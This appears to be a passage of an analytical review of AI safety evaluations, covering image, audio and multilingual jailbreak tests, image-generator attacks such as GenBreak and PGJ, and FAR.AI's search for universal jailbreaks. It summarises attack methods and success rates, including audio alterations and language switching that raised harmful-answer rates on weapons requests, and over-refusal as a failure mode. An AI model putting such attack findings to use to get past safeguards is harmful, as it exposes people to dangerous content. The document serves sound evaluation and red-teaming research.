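Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. The harm in a prompt can lie in the text, whatever the picture, or in the picture itself, for example if it contains written instructions. It can also lie only in the combination, when the text and the picture each look harmless. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how to distribute the object in one picture using the items in another. Only the pictures show that the object is a pathogen and the items are food.

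An image can also look dangerous when the request is harmless. For example, a user may upload a screenshot of a threatening message to ask how to report it. A model that refuses every request with a sensitive image would get a high safe rate but be useless to that user.

Li and Liu built their EviSafe benchmark to separate these cases. It has 1,181 scenarios, each labelled with the source of the risk, such as text in the picture, an object, a whole scene or the link between picture and question. They also made 2,452 variants by changing the detail that determines the right response, for instance by replacing the words on a sign. Where the change made a harmful prompt harmless, a model passed only if it warned or refused on the harmful version and answered the harmless one, so a model that refused everything would score zero. The eleven models passed between 30.4% and 58.4% of these pairs.

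The models also did badly on single prompts, where their responses matched the expected kind (a normal answer, a cautious answer, a warning or a refusal) in only 27.6% to 52.8% of scenarios. These figures count overcautious responses as mismatches, so they aren't safe rates. But they suggest that some of the safe responses in other image tests come from models that reacted to the wrong thing.

### Two models scored higher under attack

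In the original version of their report, Ma and colleagues tested the same five models on image inputs as on text. The table below gives safe rates in percent for four of them, all since superseded by newer models. It leaves out Doubao 1.8, which they dropped from the revised version. Doubao's average safe rate fell from 72.04% on the benchmarks to 58.68% under attack. The benchmark average covers four datasets with 4,852 prompts, and the attack average covers three with 8,138. Both averages give each dataset equal weight. Qwen3Guard judged all the responses, and refusals count as safe.

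| Model | Benchmark average | Attack average | Change (points) | Lowest attack dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.14 | 97.24 | +5.10 | 94.84 |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.32 | 78.89 | −4.43 | 60.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.53 | 75.44 | −7.09 | 61.61 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.97 | 68.34 | +0.37 | 45.65 |

Grok's published attack average is slightly wrong. Its scores on the three datasets are 45.65%, 76.04% and 85.32%, which average 69.00%, so the rise should be about 1 point. The other averages are correct.

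The abstract of the report's first version says that all models degraded substantially under attack on both text and image inputs, but GPT-5.2 and Grok did not do so on image inputs. Ma and colleagues call Grok's rise "somewhat counterintuitive" and suggest that its guardrails are shallow. The design of the test could explain the rise more simply.

Ma and colleagues used static attacks, sending each model existing sets of image-and-text prompts. They left out attacks that repeatedly query the tested model, because making adversarial images that way is slow and unstable. One of the three datasets reuses attack templates first written for text-only models. Another contains prompts that AI models had refined in conversation, but GPT-5.2 received only the finished prompts. Two of the datasets date from 2023 and 2024, so developers had plenty of time to train against them.

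The attack average also isn't a worst case. If GPT-5.2 had a 97.24% chance of responding safely to every attempt, independent of the others, it would resist all 30 attempts on only 43% of requests. The real figure would probably be higher because requests differ in difficulty.

The benchmark and attack datasets contain different requests. One benchmark tests whether models recognise harm in internet memes, which often depends on cultural background. GPT-5.2 scored 88.69% on it and Grok only 55.38%. On the attack dataset built around misleading pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 94.84% and Grok 85.32%. Grok probably scored higher under attack because the requests in that dataset were easier for it to recognise as harmful than the memes.

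The last column of the table shows how far worst-case scores can fall below the averages. Qwen3-VL, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok all did worst on the prompts that AI models had refined, scoring 21 to 23 points below their benchmark averages. GPT-5.2 scored 98.54% on those prompts, and even its lowest attack score was above its benchmark average, so it does seem to resist these published attacks well.

Ma and colleagues go further and say it is reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to stay safe under attacks that query the model repeatedly. Their own text results give reason to doubt this, because adaptive attacks worked consistently and GPT-5.2 resisted all 30 attacks on only 6 of 100 requests. An attacker can also send text without a picture, so a strong image score can't make up for a weak text score in a model that accepts both.

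A better comparison would use the same image prompts with and without attacks. The small MLCommons trial did this with five models and two attack tactics, and the average safe rate fell by 25 points under attack.

### A judge that can't see the picture

Qwen3Guard reads only text, so it is a questionable judge of image tests. If a user sends a picture of something and asks whether to drink it, and the model says yes, that answer could be harmless or dangerous depending on what the picture shows.

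This could matter for SIUO, one of the four benchmarks, in which the text and image are each harmless and only the combination is unsafe. Each of the five models got its highest benchmark score on SIUO, between 87.43% and 98.17%. Ma and colleagues conclude that models handle this kind of risk comparatively well. But the judge might also have missed unsafe answers because it didn't know what was in the picture. Ma and colleagues don't mention giving it a written description, which Li and Liu's judge had.

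### Newer models on pictures of a situation

In *Reading Scene States* (November 2026), Wu, Cheng and colleagues reported much worse results on a different kind of image prompt. They paired 75 pictures of situations with questions about what was happening or might happen next. The questions didn't state a harmful aim, but a helpful answer could advance one. Each picture appeared in its original form and in four artistic styles, which made 375 prompts.

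Across eight models, 59.4% of the prompts led to harmful help. The table shows the three commercial models, and its last column is calculated from the published results. If 64% of the pictures led to harmful help in a single style, at most 36% can have been safe in all five styles.

| Model | Harmful responses, all styles (%) | Harmful responses, worst style (%) | Safe in all five styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
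| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 64.0 | at most 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7 | 74.7 | at most 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6 | 48.0 | at most 52 |

The true shares in the last column could be much lower, because different styles may have caused failures on different pictures. Wu and colleagues could calculate them from their data, since they used the same 75 pictures and questions in every style.

These rates are far above the failure rates in Ma and colleagues' benchmarks, but they don't show that newer models are less safe. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the lighter, cheaper models in their families. The definition of success was also fairly broad. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses, and a response counted as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness, at least 3 out of 5 for detail, and at least 3 out of 5 for how well it served the harmful aim.

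The judge scored each response against the harmful aim the testers had in mind for the picture, but the model was given only the picture and a question. Some responses counted as harmful may therefore be ones that a user with an innocent purpose would want. Matching pictures with no harmful aim would show how often the models can tell the difference. The test still covers a case that the others mostly leave out, in which nothing in the wording of the question signals harm.

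### Results for speech

Some models also accept speech. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, tested both image and audio inputs. Their 1,900 harmful prompts covered general harmful content, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. Four models received the prompts as text and in altered visual forms, and three others received them as speech, both plain and altered. All seven models are now old. GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

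The requests rarely succeeded as text. In visual form, they succeeded against Llama 4 models up to 89% of the time on CBRN topics and up to 40.8% on general harmful content. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were more resistant, with peak attack success rates of 17% to 24% on CBRN topics. The 89% is the highest rate among 36 combinations of model, attack and category, so it is the worst result found rather than a typical one.

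When a synthetic voice simply read out the CBRN requests, the audio version of GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 25.0% of them. With one alteration to the sound, the rate rose to 74.0%. The requests and the judge were the same, so the alteration probably caused most of the 49-point rise. An attacker who could choose among the alterations would do at least as well, so the worst-case safe rate on these requests was at most 26%.

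Plain speech was also a problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on 19.0% of the CBRN requests. On most other requests, plain speech almost never succeeded, and most of the alterations succeeded less than 10% of the time on general harmful content. Kumar and colleagues infer that safety training on text doesn't carry over reliably to other inputs. The results fit that explanation, but the team didn't report text results for the three audio models, so the audio tests can't show how much less safe those models are when a request is spoken instead of written.

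Some developers publish too little for readers to make any of these comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports the result of its automated image-input safety test as a change of −2.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which doesn't show how often either model fails.

### How the image-generator test counted refusals

For an image generator, the harmful output is the image itself. Each request can end in a refusal, a safe image or a harmful image, and the safe rate depends heavily on whether refusals count as safe.

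Ma and colleagues tested two generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Google replaced Nano Banana Pro with Nano Banana 2 as the standard generator in its Gemini app in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026), and ByteDance has since released Seedream 5.0 Lite.

The benchmark evaluation used 315 openly harmful prompts in eight categories, including violence, sexual content, hate and intellectual property. A classifier made for the benchmark judged the images. The safe rate is the share of prompts that ended in a refusal or a safe image. The report's leaderboard lists safe rates of 60.00% for Nano Banana Pro and 47.94% for Seedream 4.5.

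The adversarial evaluation covered only nudity, violence and gore, and hate. Two attack methods, PGJ and GenBreak, each supplied 100 prompts per category, and every prompt got one attempt. Another language model, Grok 4 Fast, gave each image a toxicity score and counted it as harmful if the score was above 0.5. In this test, the published safe rate includes only safe images, not refusals.

GenBreak was the stronger attack for both generators in all three categories. The table shows how the requests ended under GenBreak, in percent.

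| Category | Nano Banana Pro: safe image | Refused | Harmful | Seedream 4.5: safe image | Refused | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73 | 2 | 25 | 30 | 58 | 12 |
| Violence and gore | 65 | 10 | 25 | 24 | 57 | 19 |
| Hate | 24 | 43 | 33 | 5 | 11 | 84 |
| Average | 54.00 | 18.33 | 27.67 | 19.67 | 42.00 | 38.33 |

Ma and colleagues report worst-case safe rates of 54.00% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for Seedream 4.5. If refusals count as safe, as they do in the benchmark, the rates under the GenBreak attack are 72.33% and 61.67%, which are 12 and 14 points higher than the models' benchmark scores.

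When refusals are counted, Seedream 4.5 also produced harmful images for a smaller share of requests than Nano Banana Pro for nudity (12% against 25%) and violence (19% against 25%), because it refused more than half of those requests. The published rates show it as less safe in every category. Its overall result is still worse when refusals are counted, but only because of hate, where 84% of requests produced a harmful image.

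A refused request produces no image, so the share of all requests that produce a harmful image is a better measure of what an attacker can obtain than the share of generated images that are harmful. Ma and colleagues argue that what matters is how a generator behaves once an attack gets past its refusals, and Seedream 4.5 is weaker by that measure. Of the images it produced under GenBreak, 29% were harmful in the nudity category, 44% in violence and 94% in hate, compared with 26%, 28% and 58% for Nano Banana Pro. These rates help a developer see which layer of protection is failing.

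### What "worst case" means in the generator test

For image generators, Ma and colleagues used the worse of the two attack methods' figures in each category, not the worst result for each request. The two methods used separate sets of prompts, so the results can't show how many requests the generators would have handled safely under both. Goodfellow criticised this older practice of reporting the strongest single attack.

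For Seedream 4.5, the published worst-case row also combines results from different attacks. Its worst refusal rates come from PGJ, while its worst harmful and safe rates come from GenBreak. The average row gives 12.00% refused, 38.33% harmful and 19.67% safe, which adds up to only 70%. Adding the published refusals to correct the safe rate would give 31.67%, about half the correct figure. Nano Banana Pro's worst figures all come from GenBreak, so its row adds up to 100%.

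A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a bad result, because a generator can turn a harmful request into a harmless picture instead of refusing it. The lowest refusal rate is the worst case only if refusal is the goal.

A third test, based on China's rules for generative AI services, uses another combination of prompts and judge. Qwen3-VL judged the images, and people reviewed the borderline cases. The published safe rate again leaves out refusals. The next table uses the same definition for all three tests, with values in percent.

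| Test | Nano Banana Pro, published | Nano Banana Pro, refusals safe | Seedream 4.5, published | Seedream 4.5, refusals safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60.00 | 60.00 | 47.94 | 47.94 |
| Attack | 54.00 | 72.33 | 19.67 | 61.67 |
| Chinese rules | 65.59 | 72.03 | 57.53 | 67.53 |

When refusals count as safe in all three tests, both generators score lowest on the benchmark. The attack test looks hardest on Ma and colleagues' leaderboard because it lists the published rates side by side.

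### Did the attacks make the generators safer?

The gap almost certainly does not look the same for image inputs and generated images. An attack method can backfire on some prompts, but the two tests differ in so many other ways that the rise is weak evidence about the attacks.

Violence, which both tests cover, shows the problem. On the benchmark's plain prompts, Ma and colleagues report an unsafe rate of more than 69% for violence. Under GenBreak, the harmful rate for violence and gore was 25% for one generator and 19% for the other. The benchmark may have used a judge with a lower threshold for calling a violent image harmful, or prompts that asked for more graphic scenes. Running both judges on the same images would help determine which explanation is right.

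The way a benchmark's prompts were selected can also lower its scores. *InGuard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for image generators, notes that some prompt sets produce unsafe images more reliably than others. Six-CD, for example, keeps only prompts that produced unsafe images in at least four of five attempts. A generator could do worse on plain prompts from a set like that than on unfiltered disguised prompts. Most of these benchmarks also contain only risky prompts, so they can't show whether a generator refuses too much.

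The benchmark rates are uncertain. The leaderboard gives 60.00% and 47.94%, which match 189 and 151 safe outcomes among the 315 prompts. But the report's main text and the project web page give 52% and 40%, which come from a chart column labelled "Average".

There are at least two possible explanations. The chart may weight the eight categories equally, while the leaderboard weights prompts equally. Or the 52% and 40% may include only safe images, since the chart shows refusals separately. Ma and colleagues put the refusal rate at about 21% for both generators, so the second explanation would give total safe rates of about 73% and 61%. Those nearly match the rates under GenBreak, so the rise under attack would disappear. But the leaderboard figures would then remain unexplained, so the first explanation seems more likely.

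Nano Banana Pro's safe rate under attack is 6 points lower than its benchmark rate, about the same, or up to 20 points higher, depending on the definition and the version of the benchmark score. These results can't establish how large the gap is.

### OpenAI's test of newer generators

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* separates the three outcomes more clearly. It compares two models released in September 2026, Sunburst and Flare, with the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI gave all three models the same prompts, designed to produce images that break its policies. The tests included the filters that check requests before generation and images afterwards. The table shows the outcomes in percent.

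| System | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |

Sunburst has a safe rate of 98.9% if blocked requests count as safe. It would be 77.0% under the definition in Ma and colleagues' attack test, which doesn't count them as safe. The difference is largest for sexual content, where OpenAI's filters blocked 89.1% of the prompts and only 0.52% produced a harmful image that a user would see. Sunburst's safe rate in that category is 99.5% if blocked requests count as safe, and would be 10.4% under Ma and colleagues' definition.

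The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% is too small to show that the newer system is safer. OpenAI compared the results prompt by prompt and found no statistically significant difference in harmful images shown, either overall or in any category. Some categories are very small. For extremism, the published rates are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the drop from 2.56% to zero probably came from a single image.

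These figures come from the developer's own test, with automatic labels based on its own policies. The prompts were adversarial but fixed, so the 1.09% is an average over prompts and doesn't measure what someone could get by rewording a blocked request several times.

Attackers outside OpenAI have found weaknesses that a fixed test set may miss. In June 2026, the British security firm Mindgard reported that slightly changing a popular, harmless-looking prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images (B2B News, *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test*, 2026). OpenAI said it had acted on the finding. The system card's models are also no longer the newest, since OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November (PCQuest, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, 2026).

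### Images that are harmful because of their use

The results of an independent test from October 2026 are much less reassuring than OpenAI's. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at images that are dangerous because of what people can do with them. A forged record or a diagram of a dangerous procedure, for example, may contain no violence or nudity. The benchmark's 669 prompts cover purposes such as guiding harmful actions, fabricating evidence and imitating official sources.

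The eleven generators refused only 2.45% of the prompts on average. Three AI models then scored each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it realised the harmful purpose. The table shows results for six of the generators.

| Generator | Refused (%) | Mean harm score (1 to 5) | Images scoring above 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38 | 4.93 | 94.62 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54 | 4.84 | 85.56 |
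| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99 | 4.59 | 62.48 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94 | 4.56 | 58.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54 | 4.37 | 38.44 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45 | 3.68 | 16.62 |

GPT Image 2 refused most often but still had the highest harm score. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable generators tended to produce more harmful images of this kind. A forged document needs legible text and a convincing layout, so a generator can score as safer simply because it draws badly. The original Nano Banana had a refusal rate of 2.69%, about the same as Nano Banana Pro's, but only 24.81% of its images scored above 4.

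Nano Banana Pro did worse than Seedream 4.5 on this benchmark, but Ma and colleagues ranked it as safer. Both rankings could be right for the kinds of image each test covers, so any comparison of the two generators' safety needs to specify the type of harm.

The contrast with OpenAI's figures is also largely due to different definitions of harm. OpenAI found that ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed a harmful image for 1.64% of its prompts, while over 90% of GPT Image 2's images scored above 4 in Zhu and colleagues' test. OpenAI measured violations of its own policies, in categories such as sexual content, violence and hate. Zhu and colleagues requested many images that may not fall into those categories or trigger a filter.

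The automatic scoring in this test seems fairly reliable. Zhu and colleagues had people rate 300 of the images, and the rank correlations between the human and automatic scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94. However, the prompts are plain benchmark requests without attacks. Some safeguards barely react to this kind of harm even then, so an attacker may not need to disguise a request.

Existing safety classifiers would miss many of these images too. Zhu and colleagues tested five classifiers on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful. Given only the image, the classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44.0%. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% from the image alone and 43.0% when also given the prompt. A test that used such a classifier as its judge would give these generators a high safe rate, with or without an attack.

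Zhu and colleagues got better results with a more detailed procedure, in which GPT-5.4 checked separately whether an image had harmful content, whether the harm was substantial and whether the image helped bring it about. The procedure caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of 200 harmless ones. With only 200 harmless images, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 2%, which would matter a great deal in a worst-case test with 30 attempts per request.

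## How does the language of a request change the result?

The language of a request changes a model's safety score only moderately on average, but the change can be much larger under a particular attack. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by public institutes from eight countries and the European Union, in which two models scored within roughly 10% to 15% of their English results in the other languages. But Ma and colleagues report an attack under which Grok 4.1 Fast was 97% safe in English and 3% safe in Chinese.

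"Multilingual safety" can mean how safely a model answers requests in a language, how accurately it classifies content in that language, or how much an attacker gains by switching languages. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might refuse every harmful request in Thai but still be bad at spotting harmful Thai posts.

### A score for judging content

The leaderboard in the first version of Ma and colleagues' report gives each text model a multilingual safety score, with GPT-5.2 in the lead at 77.50%. This score measures how well the models judge whether prompts and responses comply with safety policies, not how often their own responses are safe.

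The result is an F1 score, the measure that Qwen reports for Qwen3Guard. It combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a dataset has 100 unsafe items, and a model flags 60 of them along with 20 safe ones. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 score is 0.67. The number of safe items it correctly left unflagged doesn't affect any of these scores.

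Averaging an F1 score with safe rates would give a meaningless number, because a model could classify every item correctly and still answer harmful requests itself. A model can also get a middling F1 score without any skill. If half the items in a dataset are unsafe, a model that flags everything gets 0.67, which is also Gemini 3 Pro's overall score.

### Grok's score is probably a copying error

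Ma and colleagues used two datasets. PolyGuardPrompt covers general kinds of harm in 17 languages, with about 29,000 prompts and 29,000 responses. ML-Bench, which was still private at the time, covers 13 languages, with about 14,000 of each. It is based on AI regulations and safety guidelines from countries where people speak those languages. The two datasets together cover 18 languages, but only 12 appear in both.

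The table shows the F1 scores multiplied by 100. The mean gives equal weight to the four columns before it.

| Model | General, prompts | General, responses | Regional, prompts | Regional, responses | Mean | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 76 | 84 | 65 | 77.50 | 77.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 76 | 69 | 38 | 67.00 | 67.00 |
| Qwen3-VL | 84 | 79 | 53 | 40 | 64.00 | 64.00 |
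| Grok 4.1 Fast | 82 | 70 | 54 | 41 | 61.75 | 45.97 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 81 | 71 | 33 | 22 | 51.75 | 51.75 |

The mean matches the published score for every model except Grok. Grok's published score of 45.97 equals its average on a separate test of compliance with three sets of AI rules, where it scored 22.71%, 54.04% and 61.17%. Someone probably copied that average into the wrong column. With the correct score of 61.75, Grok moves from last place to fourth, ten points ahead of Doubao and close behind Qwen3-VL.

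### General harms and regional rules

The models' scores for recognising general kinds of harm were within 4 points of each other on prompts and within 9 on responses. On the regional rules, their scores differed by up to 51 points on prompts and 43 on responses. A moderation system that works well on general harms may therefore do badly at applying a particular country's rules.

Ma and colleagues also see a divide between languages on ML-Bench, with models struggling in "lower-resource or culturally distinct contexts" such as Japanese and Hindi. Lower-resource languages have less text available for training models. Their table only partly supports this reading. All five models scored higher in Japanese than in French when judging responses, although French has plenty of training text. GPT-5.2's score in Arabic was its joint highest for judging prompts (0.91) but its joint lowest for judging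 responses (0.55).

The dataset draws on different countries' rules, so its items probably vary in difficulty as well as language. Translating the same items into every language would separate the two, but it would lose the regional content that makes the dataset useful.

### Switching language as an attack

Grok's fall from 97% to 3% is the clearest sign that switching languages can help an attacker. Ma and colleagues say the attack conditions were identical. They mention the result while discussing a cipher-based attack, but they don't clearly identify the attack used or say how many requests they tested. They also singled out this extreme case and don't give results by language for the other attacks.

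The collapse seems to have come mostly from combining Chinese with the attack, not from Chinese alone, since Grok responded safely to 65% of the prompts in Flames, the Chinese benchmark. The comparison is rough because Flames uses different requests.

The 3% is also hard to reconcile with Grok's published worst-case safe rate of 4%, because the safe rate under any single attack in the suite can't be lower than the worst-case rate. The Chinese result must therefore come from different requests, a different judge or a separate run, unless one of the figures is wrong.

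An average over languages would hide this kind of weakness. With English and Chinese weighted equally, Grok's safe rate under the attack is 50%, but it is at most 3% against an attacker who can choose the language.

The result is also hard to attribute to a lack of language resources, a common explanation for differences between languages. *S-Eval* (2024) found that models were less safe in languages with fewer resources, and that closed models were more consistent across languages than open ones. But Grok is a closed model, and Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages. A developer can evidently have plenty of Chinese text to train on and still do too little safety training in Chinese.

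### Harm in the picture and harm in the text

The effect of language can also depend on whether the harm is in the image or the text. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100,440 image-request pairs in ten languages. In 49,440 pairs, the harm is mainly in the image and the text is fairly innocuous. In the other 51,000, the text states the harmful aim and the image is harmless. The researchers built the pairs in English first, then translated the requests and any words in the harmful images.

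The tests covered eleven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Seven were Qwen models from three generations, and the others were Gemma-3, InternVL3.5, Llama-3.2-V and MiniCPM-V-4.5. The tests also covered three stronger models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3.

Shi and colleagues report attack success rates, but they describe the prompts as straightforward requests like those of real users. The rates therefore amount to the share of plain requests that drew a harmful response, with GPT-5 as the main judge. The table gives these shares in percent.

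| Models | Harm in image: English and Chinese | Harm in image: other eight languages | Harm in text: English and Chinese | Harm in text: other eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven smaller models | 34.39 | 31.72 | 44.14 | 47.94 |
| Three stronger models | 25.00 | 21.89 | 17.56 | 29.75 |
| Gemini-3 alone | 24.67 | 22.58 | 14.67 | 28.08 |

The models did worse in English and Chinese when the harm was in the image, and worse in the other languages when it was in the text. For the smaller models, a single score per language would hide both effects because they nearly cancel out, with overall rates of 39.34% for English and Chinese and 39.96% for the other languages.

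Shi and colleagues suggest that the models understand images, including any words in them, better in English and Chinese, and so are more likely to work out what the user wants and help. In one of their examples, a model gave harmful help with a picture about malware when the prompt was in English. It misread the Arabic version and gave an irrelevant answer, which looked safe. Models have less trouble understanding harmful text, and gaps in safety training matter more there.

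If this is right, some of the apparent safety in other languages will disappear as models get better at understanding them. The evidence is mixed. The small Qwen3-VL models, from the newest of the three Qwen generations, did worse in the other eight languages even when the harm was in the image, but the larger Qwen3-VL-32B showed the original pattern.

For the best models, the evidence that language matters is stronger for text than for images. Their published rates are consistent with a sample of only 3,000 pairs, with 150 per language for each type of harm. In a sample that small, the image difference for any one of the three models could be due to chance, but Gemini-3's 13-point difference on text is far too large to be explained that way.

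The gap on harmful text also grew from one Qwen generation to the next, from 2.5 points to 7.0 and then 11.9. It grew because the rate of harmful responses fell faster in English and Chinese than in the other languages, where it halved from 70.27% to 35.70%.

The language groups need care because Shi and colleagues count only English and Chinese as high-resource and group French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish with Finnish and Norwegian. Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model with published results for each language, was safest on harmful text in Russian. The benchmark includes no languages with very little training data, so its results may not apply to them.

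Judge errors could account for some of the smaller differences. The GPT-5 judge agreed with human labels 95.83% of the time in English and 91.41% in Finnish, a gap about as large as the smaller models' 3.8-point difference on harmful text. However, a second judge, Qwen-Guard, found the same pattern for both types of harm.

### What government institutes learned about translation

The joint test described by Vij and colleagues was a project of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The paper is from 2026, but the results are older. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) first appeared in February 2025. The two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B,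 have long been superseded.

The institutes tested ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. Native speakers judged a response acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, so a refusal could count as acceptable. The mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other.

English usually scored slightly higher than other languages, but on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Models did worst on jailbreaks, with acceptability of only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. The testers had put the system instructions and the attack in the same message, which made it harder for a model to tell which instructions should take priority.

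Literal translation was inadequate. Translated prompts that kept English names mixed two languages, and machine translation into Cantonese kept switching to Mandarin. Translation can also change whether a request is harmful. One prompt was meant to test copyright infringement with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team assessing the Cantonese responses pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

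Some responses, especially in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, were gibberish or contained invented facts. A test that measures only harm would count many of these as safe. The institutes partly avoided this problem by requiring responses to be relevant and letting annotators mark a response as impossible to assess.

### Judges are less reliable in some languages

Automatic judges make errors in English, and their accuracy also varies by language. In the institutes' test, the judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause was responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often rated acceptable.

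The disagreement between the judge and human annotators in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and any other language. Relying on the judge alone could therefore have hidden a real difference between languages or created a false one. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their published rates, though most languages had few annotators. A better judge may help. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 94.53% of Japanese responses, but those were different responses from different models.

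The network's next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, each in nine languages. One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it, so these pass rates don't measure safety alone.

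In these tests, the institutes found no consistent pattern across languages. One agent did best in English, but the other did not. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so modest differences between languages could be due to chance. Translation also added noise. If the translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed, the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

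One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of the agent tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were generally too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. A single correction for leniency would therefore make the Mandarin scores less accurate.

At the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, AI developers made a non-binding commitment to do more multilingual testing. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the commitment in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. They also cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Testers in those languages can't use a second benchmark to check whether a low score is due to the model or a bad translation.

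## Do the most dangerous risk categories show the same gap?

For requests about weapons and cyberattacks, the gap depends mainly on who made the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rarely answered the plain requests, but the team found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer versions have since replaced all four models.

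The two stronger models may still be breakable despite that result. The attacks were static, and skilled people with time to adapt have broken well-defended models before.

### Why general scores say little about weapons

Developers protect some categories much more heavily than others. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. A filter built to catch questions about pathogens won't stop a request for a phishing website. Ma and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's worst-case safe rate of 6% over a mixture of harms, so we can't infer from it how well the model's biological safeguards work.

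Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClearHarm* that many general benchmarks also include medical advice, extreme political opinions and graphic violence, where developers may legitimately draw the line in different places. An attack that gets a model to write a violent story has overcome less resistance than one that gets it to explain a weapon. *ClearHarm* instead uses a set of unambiguously harmful questions, with an emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks were less successful at drawing harmful answers on this set than on StrongREJECT or SORRY-Bench.

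Even without attacks, scores differ by category. The table shows results that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025 from HELM AIR, a Stanford leaderboard that measures how well models refuse risky prompts. The best possible score is 1. All the models in the table are now old.

| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
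| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Seven of the eight models did worst on system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks. GPT-5 did best on them. Its average of 0.93 was close to Claude's 0.90, but the two models had different weak points.

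These four categories are too broad to show how a model handles the most dangerous requests. HELM AIR puts weapons under content safety with hate speech and sexual content, and it groups cyberattacks with topics such as advice in regulated professions.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 paper, tested only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests and found a large gap. Ten commercial models gave harmful answers to 33.8% of direct requests and to 86.0% under one family of attacks. The average doesn't show how much developers differed, with success rates ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model.

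### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined the techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500 based on what tends to work, without tailoring them to any model. Some attacks included a follow-up message with wording fixed in advance.

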